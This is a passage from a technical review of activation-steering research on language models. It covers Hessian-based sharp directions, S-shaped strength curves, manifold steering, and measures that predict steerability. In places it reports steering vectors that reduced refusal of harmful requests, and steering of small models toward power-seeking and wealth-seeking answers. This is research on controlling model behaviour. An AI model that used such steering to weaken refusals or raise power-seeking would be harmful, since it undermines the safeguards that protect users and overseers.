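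H_steer = α² × average over prompts of [JᵀSJ + Σ_j r_j H_j]

J is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits. S is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, r_j is the slope of the loss with respect to logit j, and H_j contains the second derivatives of that logit.

The first term remains even if every logit changes in proportion to the vector, because turning logits into a loss is itself nonlinear. It is largest in directions where a small push changes the logits a lot. Only the second term reflects curvature in the logits themselves. Azizi and colleagues say the first term typically dominates. If so, their Hessian mainly identifies directions to which the output is very sensitive, and a vector could score high on it while still having a proportional effect on a logit difference.

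Sharp directions are those with the largest second derivatives in absolute value, and flat directions are those with the smallest. Azizi and colleagues estimated both from 12 prompts at a time, for four behaviours (sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal) at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across these 36 cases, the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest second derivative to the smallest, ranged from 50 to 3,727. The highest ratio, for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, means that a step along the sharpest direction changes the slope of the loss 3,727 times as much as an equal step along the flattest.

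Azizi and colleagues then split the usual difference-in-means vector into parts. Steering with only the part along the 15 sharpest directions left the wrong word more likely than the right one on 53% to 100% of inputs. They call these directions adversarial, but random vectors also failed on 60% to 86% of inputs in most cases. These failure rates include inputs on which the unsteered model already preferred the wrong word. Steering with the part along the flattest directions had the lowest failure rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and behaviour at the best layer.

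The more practical result comes from deleting the sharp part and keeping everything else. This removed 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, which shortened it by less than 3% and turned it by at most 13 degrees. Even so, the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons on generated text. These are the results for vectors meant to make two of the models refuse harmful requests more often:

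| Model | Unsteered refusal rate | Original vector | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36% to 44% | 88% to 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24% to 52% | 74% to 76% |

The original vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. Even when Azizi and colleagues reversed them, the cleaned vectors still did better by 23 to 38 percentage points in all four refusal cases they compared. But removing too many directions can hurt. For sycophancy in Llama, deleting 5 directions worked best, and deleting 25 made the result worse.

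This is good evidence that a small part of a steering vector can cause most of the harm. It is weaker evidence that curvature is the cause, because deleting that part also changes the vector's first-order effect. The mathematical limits on what is lost by the deletion hold at strength 1, but some of the generation tests used strengths of 3 or 5.

Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, deliberately look for sensitive directions. They take the Jacobian from one layer to a later one and find its top singular vectors, the directions in which a small push of fixed length changes the later layer most. This takes about 15 forward passes per pair of layers. On seven evaluations of AI-risk behaviours in Qwen3 14B, these vectors steered more strongly than difference-in-means vectors. Measured by logits, they came close to MELBO, a method that uses more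 compute to search with the full nonlinear model, but MELBO did modestly better on generated text.

So the gradient can help find a useful direction even where it can't show how far to push. The two methods measure sensitivity differently, so this result need not contradict the idea that sensitive directions are harmful. Azizi and colleagues averaged over prompts and measured the loss for a target word, while Ayyub and Strand measured the change in a later hidden state. A direction can have a large effect on a hidden state without being among the sharpest for a particular word.

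### S-shaped curves and peaks

Because probabilities are bounded, even a perfectly proportional effect on logits gives an S-shaped curve in probability. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a forecast on this. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make statements typical of, for instance, a narcissist, and varied both the steering strength and the number N of examples in the prompt. Their formula for the log odds of an answer that fits the persona is

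log odds = k + sα + γN^(1−r)

where k is the starting level, s is the effect per unit of strength, and γ and r describe how evidence from examples accumulates. Steering and examples simply add up, so a stronger push means that the model needs fewer examples to switch.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona's answer became the more likely one (r = 0.97). The S-shape held for strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two others, and broke down outside those ranges. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and in some models it had no clear effect.

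Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, which can hide how each question responds. Suppose two questions start at log odds of −4 and 4, and steering adds 2 to both, then another 2. Their average probability goes from 50% to 56% to 75%. Converted to log odds, that average rises by 0.23 and then by 0.86, so it bends even though each question responds in a straight line. Bends in individual curves can also cancel out and leave the average straight.

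With more than two possible words, a word's probability can rise and then fall. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for a simplified model whose logits respond proportionally to the vector. Three words with starting logits of 4, 2 and 0 illustrate the point, if steering raises them by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of strength:

| Strength | First word | Second word | Third word |
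|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

The second word's probability peaks at strength 2, although its logit keeps rising relative to the first word's. An experimenter who tracked only the probability might conclude that the vector had reversed its effect. Where the peak falls also depends on the starting logits, so the best strength varies between prompts even when the vector shifts their logits identically.

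In the simplified model, the combined probability of the target concept's words rises steadily along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven real models, with concepts such as joy and evil. The probabilities of most individual words peaked as predicted, and the concept curves were mostly S-shaped. Some curves departed from that shape where the steered model began producing strings of punctuation.

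The theory also predicts how steering harms a model's general performance. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss on its training text, so the slope of that loss with respect to α is zero at α = 0, and the loss grows as α² when α is small. Doubling a weak push therefore doubles the intended effect but quadruples the damage, which favours gentle steering. In real models, the loss on web text was also U-shaped around α = 0.

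*FishBack* (2026) gives a radius within which a similar quadratic law approximates how far steering moves the whole distribution over next words. If the quadratic term is at least ½m‖δh‖² for a change δh in the hidden state, and the higher-order terms are at most C‖δh‖³, then the higher-order terms stay within a fraction η of the quadratic term for ‖δh‖ up to ηm/(2C), provided the cubic bound holds over that range.

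At very high strengths, the damage stops growing. The hidden state is almost entirely αv, and the rescaling before the output matrix divides by its size, so the logits approach fixed values that depend only on v. Steering is then nearly uniform across inputs but useless, because the output barely depends on the prompt.

### Does reference bend more than agreement?

No study seems to have measured a, b and c for an article, a verb and a pronoun in the same model. The steering experiments above concern personas, sentiment, refusal and similar behaviours instead. The closest comparison comes from attribution patching.

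Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, replaced the activations of single MLP neurons and compared the resulting changes in a logit difference with the changes estimated from the gradient. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, factual recall and indirect object identification. The last uses sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", so the model has to choose between two people but doesn't have to interpret a pronoun. The table gives the total error of the gradient's estimates as a share of the total effect.

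| Model | Choosing the name | Recalling a fact | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | over 2% | 1% or less | between 1% and 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | between 1% and 2% | over 2% | between 1% and 2% |

The order changes from model to model, and choosing a name is not consistently worse than agreement. The figures for the largest model are the least certain because its result for names is based on only ten prompts.

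Zhang and Wang's earlier tests on whole attention heads gave larger errors. In the four models where they tested both tasks, the errors were 15% to 22% for choosing a name and 42% to 69% for recalling a fact. But they swapped names in the first task and inserted a random word in the second, so the difference between the tasks may come from the size of the change rather than the kind of processing.

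There is still reason to expect strong curvature when a model uses attention to select one earlier word. Suppose an attention head gives two nouns scores of 6 and 1, so that the second receives 0.7% of the attention. Raising the second score by 6 gives it 73%, but extrapolating from the initial slope gives less than 5%. *AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as a cause of missed effects, especially for queries and keys, and corrects for it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

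Binding could produce curvature in a different way. On the grid that Dai and colleagues found, each answer's logit peaks at the centre of its own cell, so its slope there is zero and any decrease starts with the second-order term. Changing a single neuron is probably too small a step to change which noun a head selects or to move from one cell to the next, so the low errors in the table are a poor guide to the effect of a full-strength steering vector.

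## Curved arrangements of hidden states

Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state moves it in a straight line, but the states a model naturally produces may lie on a curve or a curved surface. This is called representation curvature.

Weekdays are the standard example, because some models arrange them in a circle. Suppose the seven days sit at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside. Its midpoint, a state that ordinary text never produces, is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

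The line ends at Thursday, so adding the full vector to Monday works. But the same vector fails from other starting points. Adding it to Thursday should give Sunday, three days later, but it gives a point 2.9 from the centre, still roughly in Thursday's direction.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to the training text. How often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces a circle for months and a smooth curve for years in word embedding models, and their predictions also match the representations in large language models. The shapes remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together.

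### How this differs from response curvature

Response curvature means that the output changes nonlinearly as steering strength increases. The steering Hessian of Azizi and colleagues measures a related curvature in the loss. Hidden states can have a curved arrangement without response curvature, and vice versa.

To see curved states with a straight response, suppose each day's logit is 10 times the hidden state's coordinate in that day's direction, and the logit of "the" is always 5:

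| Hidden state | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 10 | 6.2 | −2.2 | −9.0 | 5 |
| Halfway along the line | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| At Thursday | −9.0 | −2.2 | 6.2 | 10 | 5 |

Every logit changes at a constant rate along the line, so the response curvature is zero. The model would still output "the" at the halfway point, which it would never do on the circle, where the highest weekday logit is always at least 9.

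Steering can have a nonlinear effect on the output even when the natural states for a feature all lie on one straight line. Moderate steering along that line keeps the hidden state among the natural ones, but if it makes an attention head switch from one noun to another, the output can change slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

### Steering along the surface

A steering method can follow a curve if it adapts the vector to the starting point. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives a simple formula for this. Let z be a state's position along the curve and γ(z) the corresponding point in the space of hidden states. To move a distance α along the curve, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds

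γ(z + α) − γ(z)

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, then the difference γ(z + α) − γ(z) is αw, which is an ordinary steering vector. If the curve bends, the difference also depends on z.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this idea mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model what day comes four days after Monday, for example, and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They reduced the hidden states at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged the states for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

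They fitted another curve to the model's outputs. Each output was a list of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one for all other tokens combined. Taking the square root of each probability turns the straight-line distance between two lists into the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Distances along the output curve closely matched distances along the curve of hidden states, but matched straight-line distances between hidden states less well.

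To steer, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the hidden state with 50 successive points on the way from one answer's average to another's, either along the curve or along a straight line. At each point they compared the output distribution p with the closest distribution q on the output curve, using

−log Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

This is zero if the two are identical and grows as they diverge. The last two columns of the table give the total over the path, so lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

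| Task | Correlation with output distance: along the curve | Correlation with output distance: straight line | Departure from natural outputs: along the curve | Departure from natural outputs: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next, whereas steering along the straight path made it jump between non-adjacent days. In the demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, by the same researchers, part of the straight path produced tokens that weren't weekdays.

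Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for hidden states that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The paths they found matched the curve of hidden states better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays). Because the search targeted only the outputs, this is good evidence that the bend matters to the model's output.

The method also worked on a two-dimensional surface. The model read a random walk over a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in that direction, with little change in the other direction.

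The comparison has limited relevance to ordinary steering, though. Both paths begin and end at the same states, so their scores differ only because of the states in between, and someone who wants "Thursday" instead of "Monday" can skip those and go straight to the end. Both methods also replace the hidden state with a chosen point, while ordinary steering adds the same vector to whatever state the prompt has produced.

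The tasks are also unusual because the curved feature is itself the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the method works on quantities the model uses to reach its answer, such as the subject's number when it predicts a verb.

Fitting the curve also required knowing the order of the days in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns the surface from hidden states without labels and uses the same measure of naturalness.

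### Curveball steering

For behaviours such as power-seeking, nobody knows the right shape in advance. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to measure how far such states depart from a flat arrangement. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress each hidden state into a short code and then reconstruct it, and used them to estimate the ratio

R = distance along the surface / straight-line distance

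for 500 random pairs of states per behaviour. Between opposite points on a circle, for example, R would be π/2, or about 1.57. Raval and colleagues found many pairs with ratios well above 1, and the ratios differed between behaviours.

This is weaker evidence of curvature than it seems. They measured the distance along the surface in the units of the hidden states, but measured the straight-line distance between the compressed codes. If the autoencoder triples every distance when it expands a code, R will be 3 even on a flat surface. If it stretches some regions more than others, R will also vary from pair to pair.

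*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports uniformly low curvature in the hidden states of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Linear steering can still move hidden states off a slightly curved surface if the steering vector is long enough, just as a long straight line drifts away from a large circle that bends only slightly at each point.

The steering method itself doesn't depend on the ratio. It uses kernel principal component analysis with the kernel

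k(x, y) = (x·y + c)^p

where p is usually 2 or 3. With p = 2, this amounts to describing each hidden state by its entries together with their squares and products, then keeping the 20 directions in which these descriptions vary most. Some curves become straight in such a description. The points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on a bend, for example, but plotting the second number against the square of the first gives a straight line.

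For each generated token, Curveball converts the hidden state into this description, adds a fixed vector and converts the result back. It also restores the part of the original state that the conversion lost. The resulting change to the hidden state varies in length and direction from token to token.

Raval and colleagues compared this with difference-in-means steering in two small models. The first four rows show the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. The other rows show the increase in an AI judge's score out of 100.

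| Target | Llama 3.2 1B: Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B: linear | Phi 3.5 mini: Curveball | Phi 3.5 mini: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
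| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviours, but in only three of the eight on style. Linear steering barely affected any of the four behaviours in Phi, perhaps because the linear vectors were poor, so Curveball's very large gain for corrigibility in that model is hard to interpret.

The gains could also come from differences between clusters of hidden states rather than from curvature. When Raval and colleagues divided Llama's starting states for corrigibility into clusters, the best steering vector differed between clusters. A method that adapts its steering to the state could exploit this even if every cluster were flat. Adapting didn't help here, though, since corrigibility was the only behaviour in Llama on which Curveball did worse.

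### Length and angle

Adding a steering vector to a hidden state usually changes its direction and increases its length, and some researchers attribute the damage from strong steering to the extra length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two effects by describing each state with its length r and the cosine c of its angle to the steering vector.

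The same push affects these differently in different states. If a state of length 10 is at right angles to the steering vector, a push of 10 increases its length to 14.1 and its cosine from 0 to 0.71. If the state has length 20, the same push gives a length of 22.4 and a cosine of only 0.45. To reach a chosen cosine γ, the strength must be

α = r [γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c]

For a given starting angle, the required strength is therefore proportional to the length of the hidden state.

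Aparin and Gaintseva compared six steering methods in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment data sets. The methods differed in whether they kept the hidden state's length and whether they gave every token the same final angle.

The angles of the hidden states carried nearly all the information about these concepts. On one sentiment data set, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states was 92.5% accurate. Rescaling every state to the same length lowered its accuracy only to 92.4%. A probe given only the lengths was 53.4% accurate, which is close to chance.

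But keeping the states' original length made strong steering more damaging. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned every state to a cosine of 0.7, making the states 20% longer reduced perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8 compared with leaving their length unchanged. Steering success varied by only about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. Shrinking the states back to their original length after ordinary fixed-vector steering also made little difference. The extra length therefore doesn't seem to be the main source of damage.

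Another test kept both the length and the cosine fixed and rotated the rest of the state. Perplexity rose in almost every case, most steeply when the rotation was along directions in which natural states vary a lot. So steering can disturb other information the model needs even when it gets the length and the target feature right.

None of this directly tests whether leaving a curved surface causes the damage, because a state can leave the surface while its length hardly changes. Suppose the weekday circle's centre is 10 from the origin and every point on the circle is 10.05 from the origin. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is then also about 10 from the origin. Lengthening that state by half a percent, to match the points on the circle, would leave it almost as close to the circle's centre as before.

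### Which linguistic features lie on curves?

The clearest examples of curved arrangements are the hidden states for words and quantities with a natural order, such as weekdays, months, years, letters and ages. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the hidden states for a count of characters also follow a curve, which runs through six dimensions.

The evidence on structure is less clear. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, which resembles the nesting of clauses, along with indentation, table positions and the size of numbers. In all three models, over 90% of the variation between the average states for different bracket depths lay along one direction, so the averages fell close to a straight line. In Gemma 2 2B, however, much of that variation came from the contrast between depth 0 and all other depths.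 Indentation needed two or three directions in the Gemma models, while the size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether changing any of these representations changes what the model writes.

Curvature is a weaker explanation for steering failures when a feature has only two values, such as singular and plural or "a" and "an". The average hidden states for the two values always lie on a straight line, and there is no third value that a straight path between them could miss. Steering can still overshoot, and the shift from singular to plural can still vary from noun to noun, but both can happen without curvature.

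Tense has three values, so its hidden states could lie along a curve. Klerings and colleagues found a separate cluster of hidden states for each tense, but they described the clusters with directions and did not test whether the present lies on the line between past and future. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that the distance and direction between two words' hidden states reveal how the words are syntactically related, but this doesn't establish that the states lie on a curve either.

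Nobody seems to have examined the shape of the hidden states that models form when processing pronouns or control sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". The nearest evidence comes from *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou gave models lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and asked what one of the people eats. Zhou measured how the final token's hidden state changes when the question switches from one fact to another, averaged this change over many lists, and added the average once, at one layer, when models processed lists with new names and foods.

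With four facts, the vectors produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, 53.9% in Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. This is evidence that a fixed vector can change which earlier item a model retrieves, and it is much stronger than the evidence from the failed steering of control sentences. The steering also required less intervention than the experiments by Feng and Steinhardt, who edited several tokens at every layer. But the questions named the person, so the model didn't have to interpret a pronoun.

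The vectors worked even though the positions in a list do not lie on a straight line. In Qwen, the four positions form a tetrahedron, and in lists of eight they form a chain in which later positions crowd together. Zhou's explanation is that each hidden state is approximately

h = (a part that depends on the list) + a_p

where a_p is an address for the p-th fact, the same in every list. The vector a_2 − a_1 then leads from the first fact to the second regardless of where the other addresses lie. The price is a separate vector for each change of position, which makes twelve for a list of four facts.

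After allowing for differences between models, an address's distance from its nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation in how often the vectors reached it.

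## Measurements that forecast whether a direction will steer

The Taylor radius forecasts how far a vector's effect stays proportional to its strength, but this is little help if the vector pushes half of the inputs the wrong way. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately and found that it was often the opposite of what they intended.

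They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 data sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an AI assistant's personality and attitudes. For each data set, they built a difference-in-means vector from answers that matched a behaviour and answers that did not. They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other. They measured steerability as the slope of the best-fit line for this logit difference against steering strength. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

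The slopes varied widely within every data set and were negative for almost half of the inputs in several of them. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better in some data sets when the desired answer was labelled "A" and in others when it was labelled "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training examples. A pronoun experiment could have a similar bias if a vector worked only when the intended person came first in the sentence.

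Data sets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. Steerability therefore seems to depend heavily on the concept and the examples, so later studies looked for warning signs in the hidden states used to build the vector.

### Agreement among the training pairs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B on 36 data sets of the same kind. They built each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other prompts. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets.

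Let δ_i be the difference between the two hidden states in pair i, so that the steering vector v is the average of all the δ_i. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and v:

(1/n) Σ_i (δ_i·v) / (‖δ_i‖ ‖v‖)

Here are two examples with two pairs each, in which every difference has length 5:

| Differences | Average | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
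| (4, 3) and (4, −3) | (4, 0) | 0.8 |
| (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8) | (1.4, 0) | 0.28 |

The average approximates both differences fairly well in the first example, but in the second it leaves out most of the difference between the states in each pair.

Braun and colleagues found that data sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The effects may be larger partly because the vectors are longer (4 versus 1.4 in the table), since less of each difference cancels out in the average when the differences agree. A longer vector has a larger effect at the same strength, but an experimenter could compensate for a shorter one by raising the strength. Length can't explain the reversals, because lengthening a vector doesn't change the sign of its effect, at least while the steering is weak.

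The score is also too high when there are few pairs, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. If n differences have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, the score is still 1/√n. That is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.25 for 16, the number of control sentences Lu and colleagues wrote in each language.

### Separation along the vector

The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes. Take each hidden state's coordinate along v, and let m₊ and m₋ be the average coordinates of the two classes and s₊² and s₋² their variances. The discriminability index is

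d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

If three singular nouns have coordinates 0, 1 and 2 and their plurals have 4, 5 and 6, d′ is 4.9. If the singulars have −2, 1 and 4 and the plurals have 2, 5 and 8, the averages are still 4 apart, but the classes overlap and d′ falls to 1.6.

Higher separation was also associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. In a longer account of the same work, Braun reports that the less steerable data sets were also less well separated along directions found by two kinds of linear classifier.

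Directional agreement and separation correlated across the data sets, but they measure different things. In the example with overlapping classes, each plural is exactly 4 above its singular. If nothing else differs, agreement is perfect, and adding 4 turns every singular state into the matching plural one. The classes overlap only because the singular values differ from noun to noun. Agreement therefore looks like the more relevant measure for minimal pairs.

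Agreement among the training pairs is less useful for deciding how to build a vector. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples raised agreement, but no type of prompt clearly steered better than the rest. Presumably the instructions made all the pairs differ in the same way, whether or not that difference controlled the answer.

### Signal and noise

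*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends these tests to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 data sets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖v‖² / (total variance of one class + total variance of the other)

The total variance is the sum of the variances in all dimensions, whereas d′ uses only the variance along v. The table shows how strongly this ratio and three other measurements correlated with steerability, as Tan and colleagues define it, across all combinations of data set and layer.

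| Measurement | Correlation, range over the six models |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| How well the classes stay separable when projected onto a few random dimensions | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Number of dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Across all models, the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 after controlling for either the data set or the layer. Vector length is a concern here too, because it appears in the ratio and also affects the slope. On the personality data sets, however, the ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, except in one model.

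The weak result in the last row is no surprise, since a property can occupy several directions and still be easy to steer.

To find out what the ratio detects, the study also used artificial hidden states of the form

x = αv₀ + Σ_i β_i f_i

where v₀ is the true direction of the target feature, the f_i are the directions of other features, and only k of those are active at once. The two classes differed only in the average value of α. The researchers computed a difference in means from 400 pairs and measured its cosine similarity to v₀. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with this similarity, −0.33 with k, and about zero with the largest overlap between features.

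So the ratio mostly indicates whether the examples are clean enough to recover the direction. A low score on reference might only mean that the sentences are too few or poorly matched. But the simulation contained no language model and no steering, so it can't show that a correctly recovered direction controls the output.

Overlap may matter somewhat in real models. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features with close neighbours tended to be harder to steer, but the correlations were only about −0.1 to −0.3 at three layers of a 2-billion-parameter model. How often features were active together did not reliably predict how hard they were to steer.

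### Perfect separation without control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports the most problematic result for all these measurements. It tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, both a linear classifier and the difference in means could separate the two kinds of question perfectly. Yet adding the difference-in-means vector, which should have made the model more cautious, made it refuse less often and invent more answers.

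The likely reason is that the two studies' pairs contrast different things. Braun and colleagues contrasted two answers to the same question, so their vectors reflect a choice about the output. Galeone and colleagues contrasted two kinds of question, and the model may represent that difference without using it to decide whether to answer. A vector built from "author" and "authors" also contrasts inputs, so it depends on the model using the difference when it reaches the verb.

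Galeone and colleagues also considered forecasting from the angle between a direction that detects a behaviour and one that controls it. This angle isn't very informative, because in a space of 2,304 dimensions many different directions can separate the same two classes. For invented entities, where steering failed, the cosine was 0.12, which is close to a right angle, but it was equally low for a behaviour that was easy to steer. In that case, one direction taken from the output matrix both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its JSON output in code formatting. A direction built from hidden states for the same behaviour was almost at right angles to the first.

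### Reading the answer early

Billa's linear accessibility profile instead uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there. Linear accessibility, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the right word already has the highest logit at that layer. Measuring it takes no training.

Billa also trained a small neural network to adjust the hidden state before applying the output matrix. The accuracy with this network, A_mlp, shows whether the information is present in some less direct form. Together the two numbers define three regimes:

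| A_mlp | A_lin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model has not yet represented the concept at this layer, and no steering method will work |
| High | Low | The concept is present, but difference in means will fail; a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | Difference in means will work |

The main test used 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each family, Billa compared the highest A_lin at any layer with the largest increase steering produced in the target answer's probability. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

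Those figures are slightly inflated because many families scored close to zero on both measures. Among families with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but still 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these correlations is based on only 9 to 14 families. A_lin also tends to be high where the model answers correctly without steering, so the profile may partly reflect which tasks the model can do.

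The families also had to be closely matched. When Billa compared tasks that differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Comparing an article, a verb and a pronoun will raise the same problem.

### Why a fact can be present and not respond

For questions such as which country Paris is the capital of, Billa's small network recovered over half of the answers in Gemma from layer 7 onwards, while the output matrix alone recovered less than a tenth before layer 22. The success of steering tracked how well the output matrix recovered answers. Billa built a vector to replace "London" with "Paris" and added it while the model continued "Big Ben is located in". At layer 22, the model wrote "the heart of Paris, France", but at layer 13, the middle layer that experimenters often choose, the continuation did not change.

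The accuracy of ordinary linear classifiers would not have shown where steering would fail. In Gemma, they were over 93% accurate at every layer on all five tasks in this part of the study. On a task about continuing sequences, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the probability of "November" by 0.004, compared with 0.35 at the best layer for steering.

Billa's explanation is that the vector acts roughly as if it were multiplied directly by the output matrix. In a middle layer, the difference between London and Paris prompts may consist of information about landmarks and countries that the model has not yet turned into a city name. Multiplying that difference by the output matrix favours unrelated words.

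This can't be the whole explanation, because the later layers do turn the natural information into "Paris", and we would expect them to do something similar with the added vector. Perhaps their response depends on the rest of the hidden state, which still contains everything the model has computed about London. The added vector may also have been too small. Billa added the difference at its natural size, which was too small in the single-layer tests by Shih and colleagues as well. A concept that can't be steered at strength 1 might be steerable at strength 30.

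Nadaf's function vectors are a clearer exception, since they steer well even though the output matrix mostly links them to unrelated words. Billa's own results also include a concept that the output matrix could decode but steering could not change. For "even" and "odd", A_lin reached 0.27 in Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The word "odd" ranked below 13,000th among the words the vector promoted.

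### When steerability appears in training

A model can also gain an ability before steering can make it use that ability. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, took copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved throughout its training and briefly fine-tuned each to follow instructions. They then tried to steer each copy towards six emotions, and ChatGPT rated how strongly the output expressed them.

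Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Before that point, the model could already express anger when prompted. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and responded more weakly. On common-sense questions, steering towards correct answers made the model less accurate early in training and more accurate later.

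She and colleagues attribute the change to the hidden states lining up more closely with the steering vector as training went on. Before about 48% of training, the anger vector was hardly distinguishable from noise. However, they used the same steering strength for every copy of the model. The response to steering is often S-shaped, so even if the strength needed fell gradually during training, steering at a fixed strength could seem to start working quite suddenly.

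Li and Webb found a similar gap between ability and steerability in some of their small models. A model that gets its verbs and pronouns right may not be steerable on either.

### What the measurements would predict for grammar and reference

No study seems to have validated any of these measurements on subject-verb agreement, pronouns or control. Two of Billa's families have names that suggest related tasks. In one, the answers are "singular" and "plural", so the model names the grammatical number and does not have to choose a verb. This family had a modest A_lin of 0.14 in Gemma, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.05. In the other, the answers are "he" and "she", and the A_lin of 0.50 is the highest of all. Billa gives two very different steering effects for this second family, 0.151 in the full list and 0.012 in a discussion of failures, so it is hard to count the result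 for or against the method.

The measurements would make different forecasts for language:

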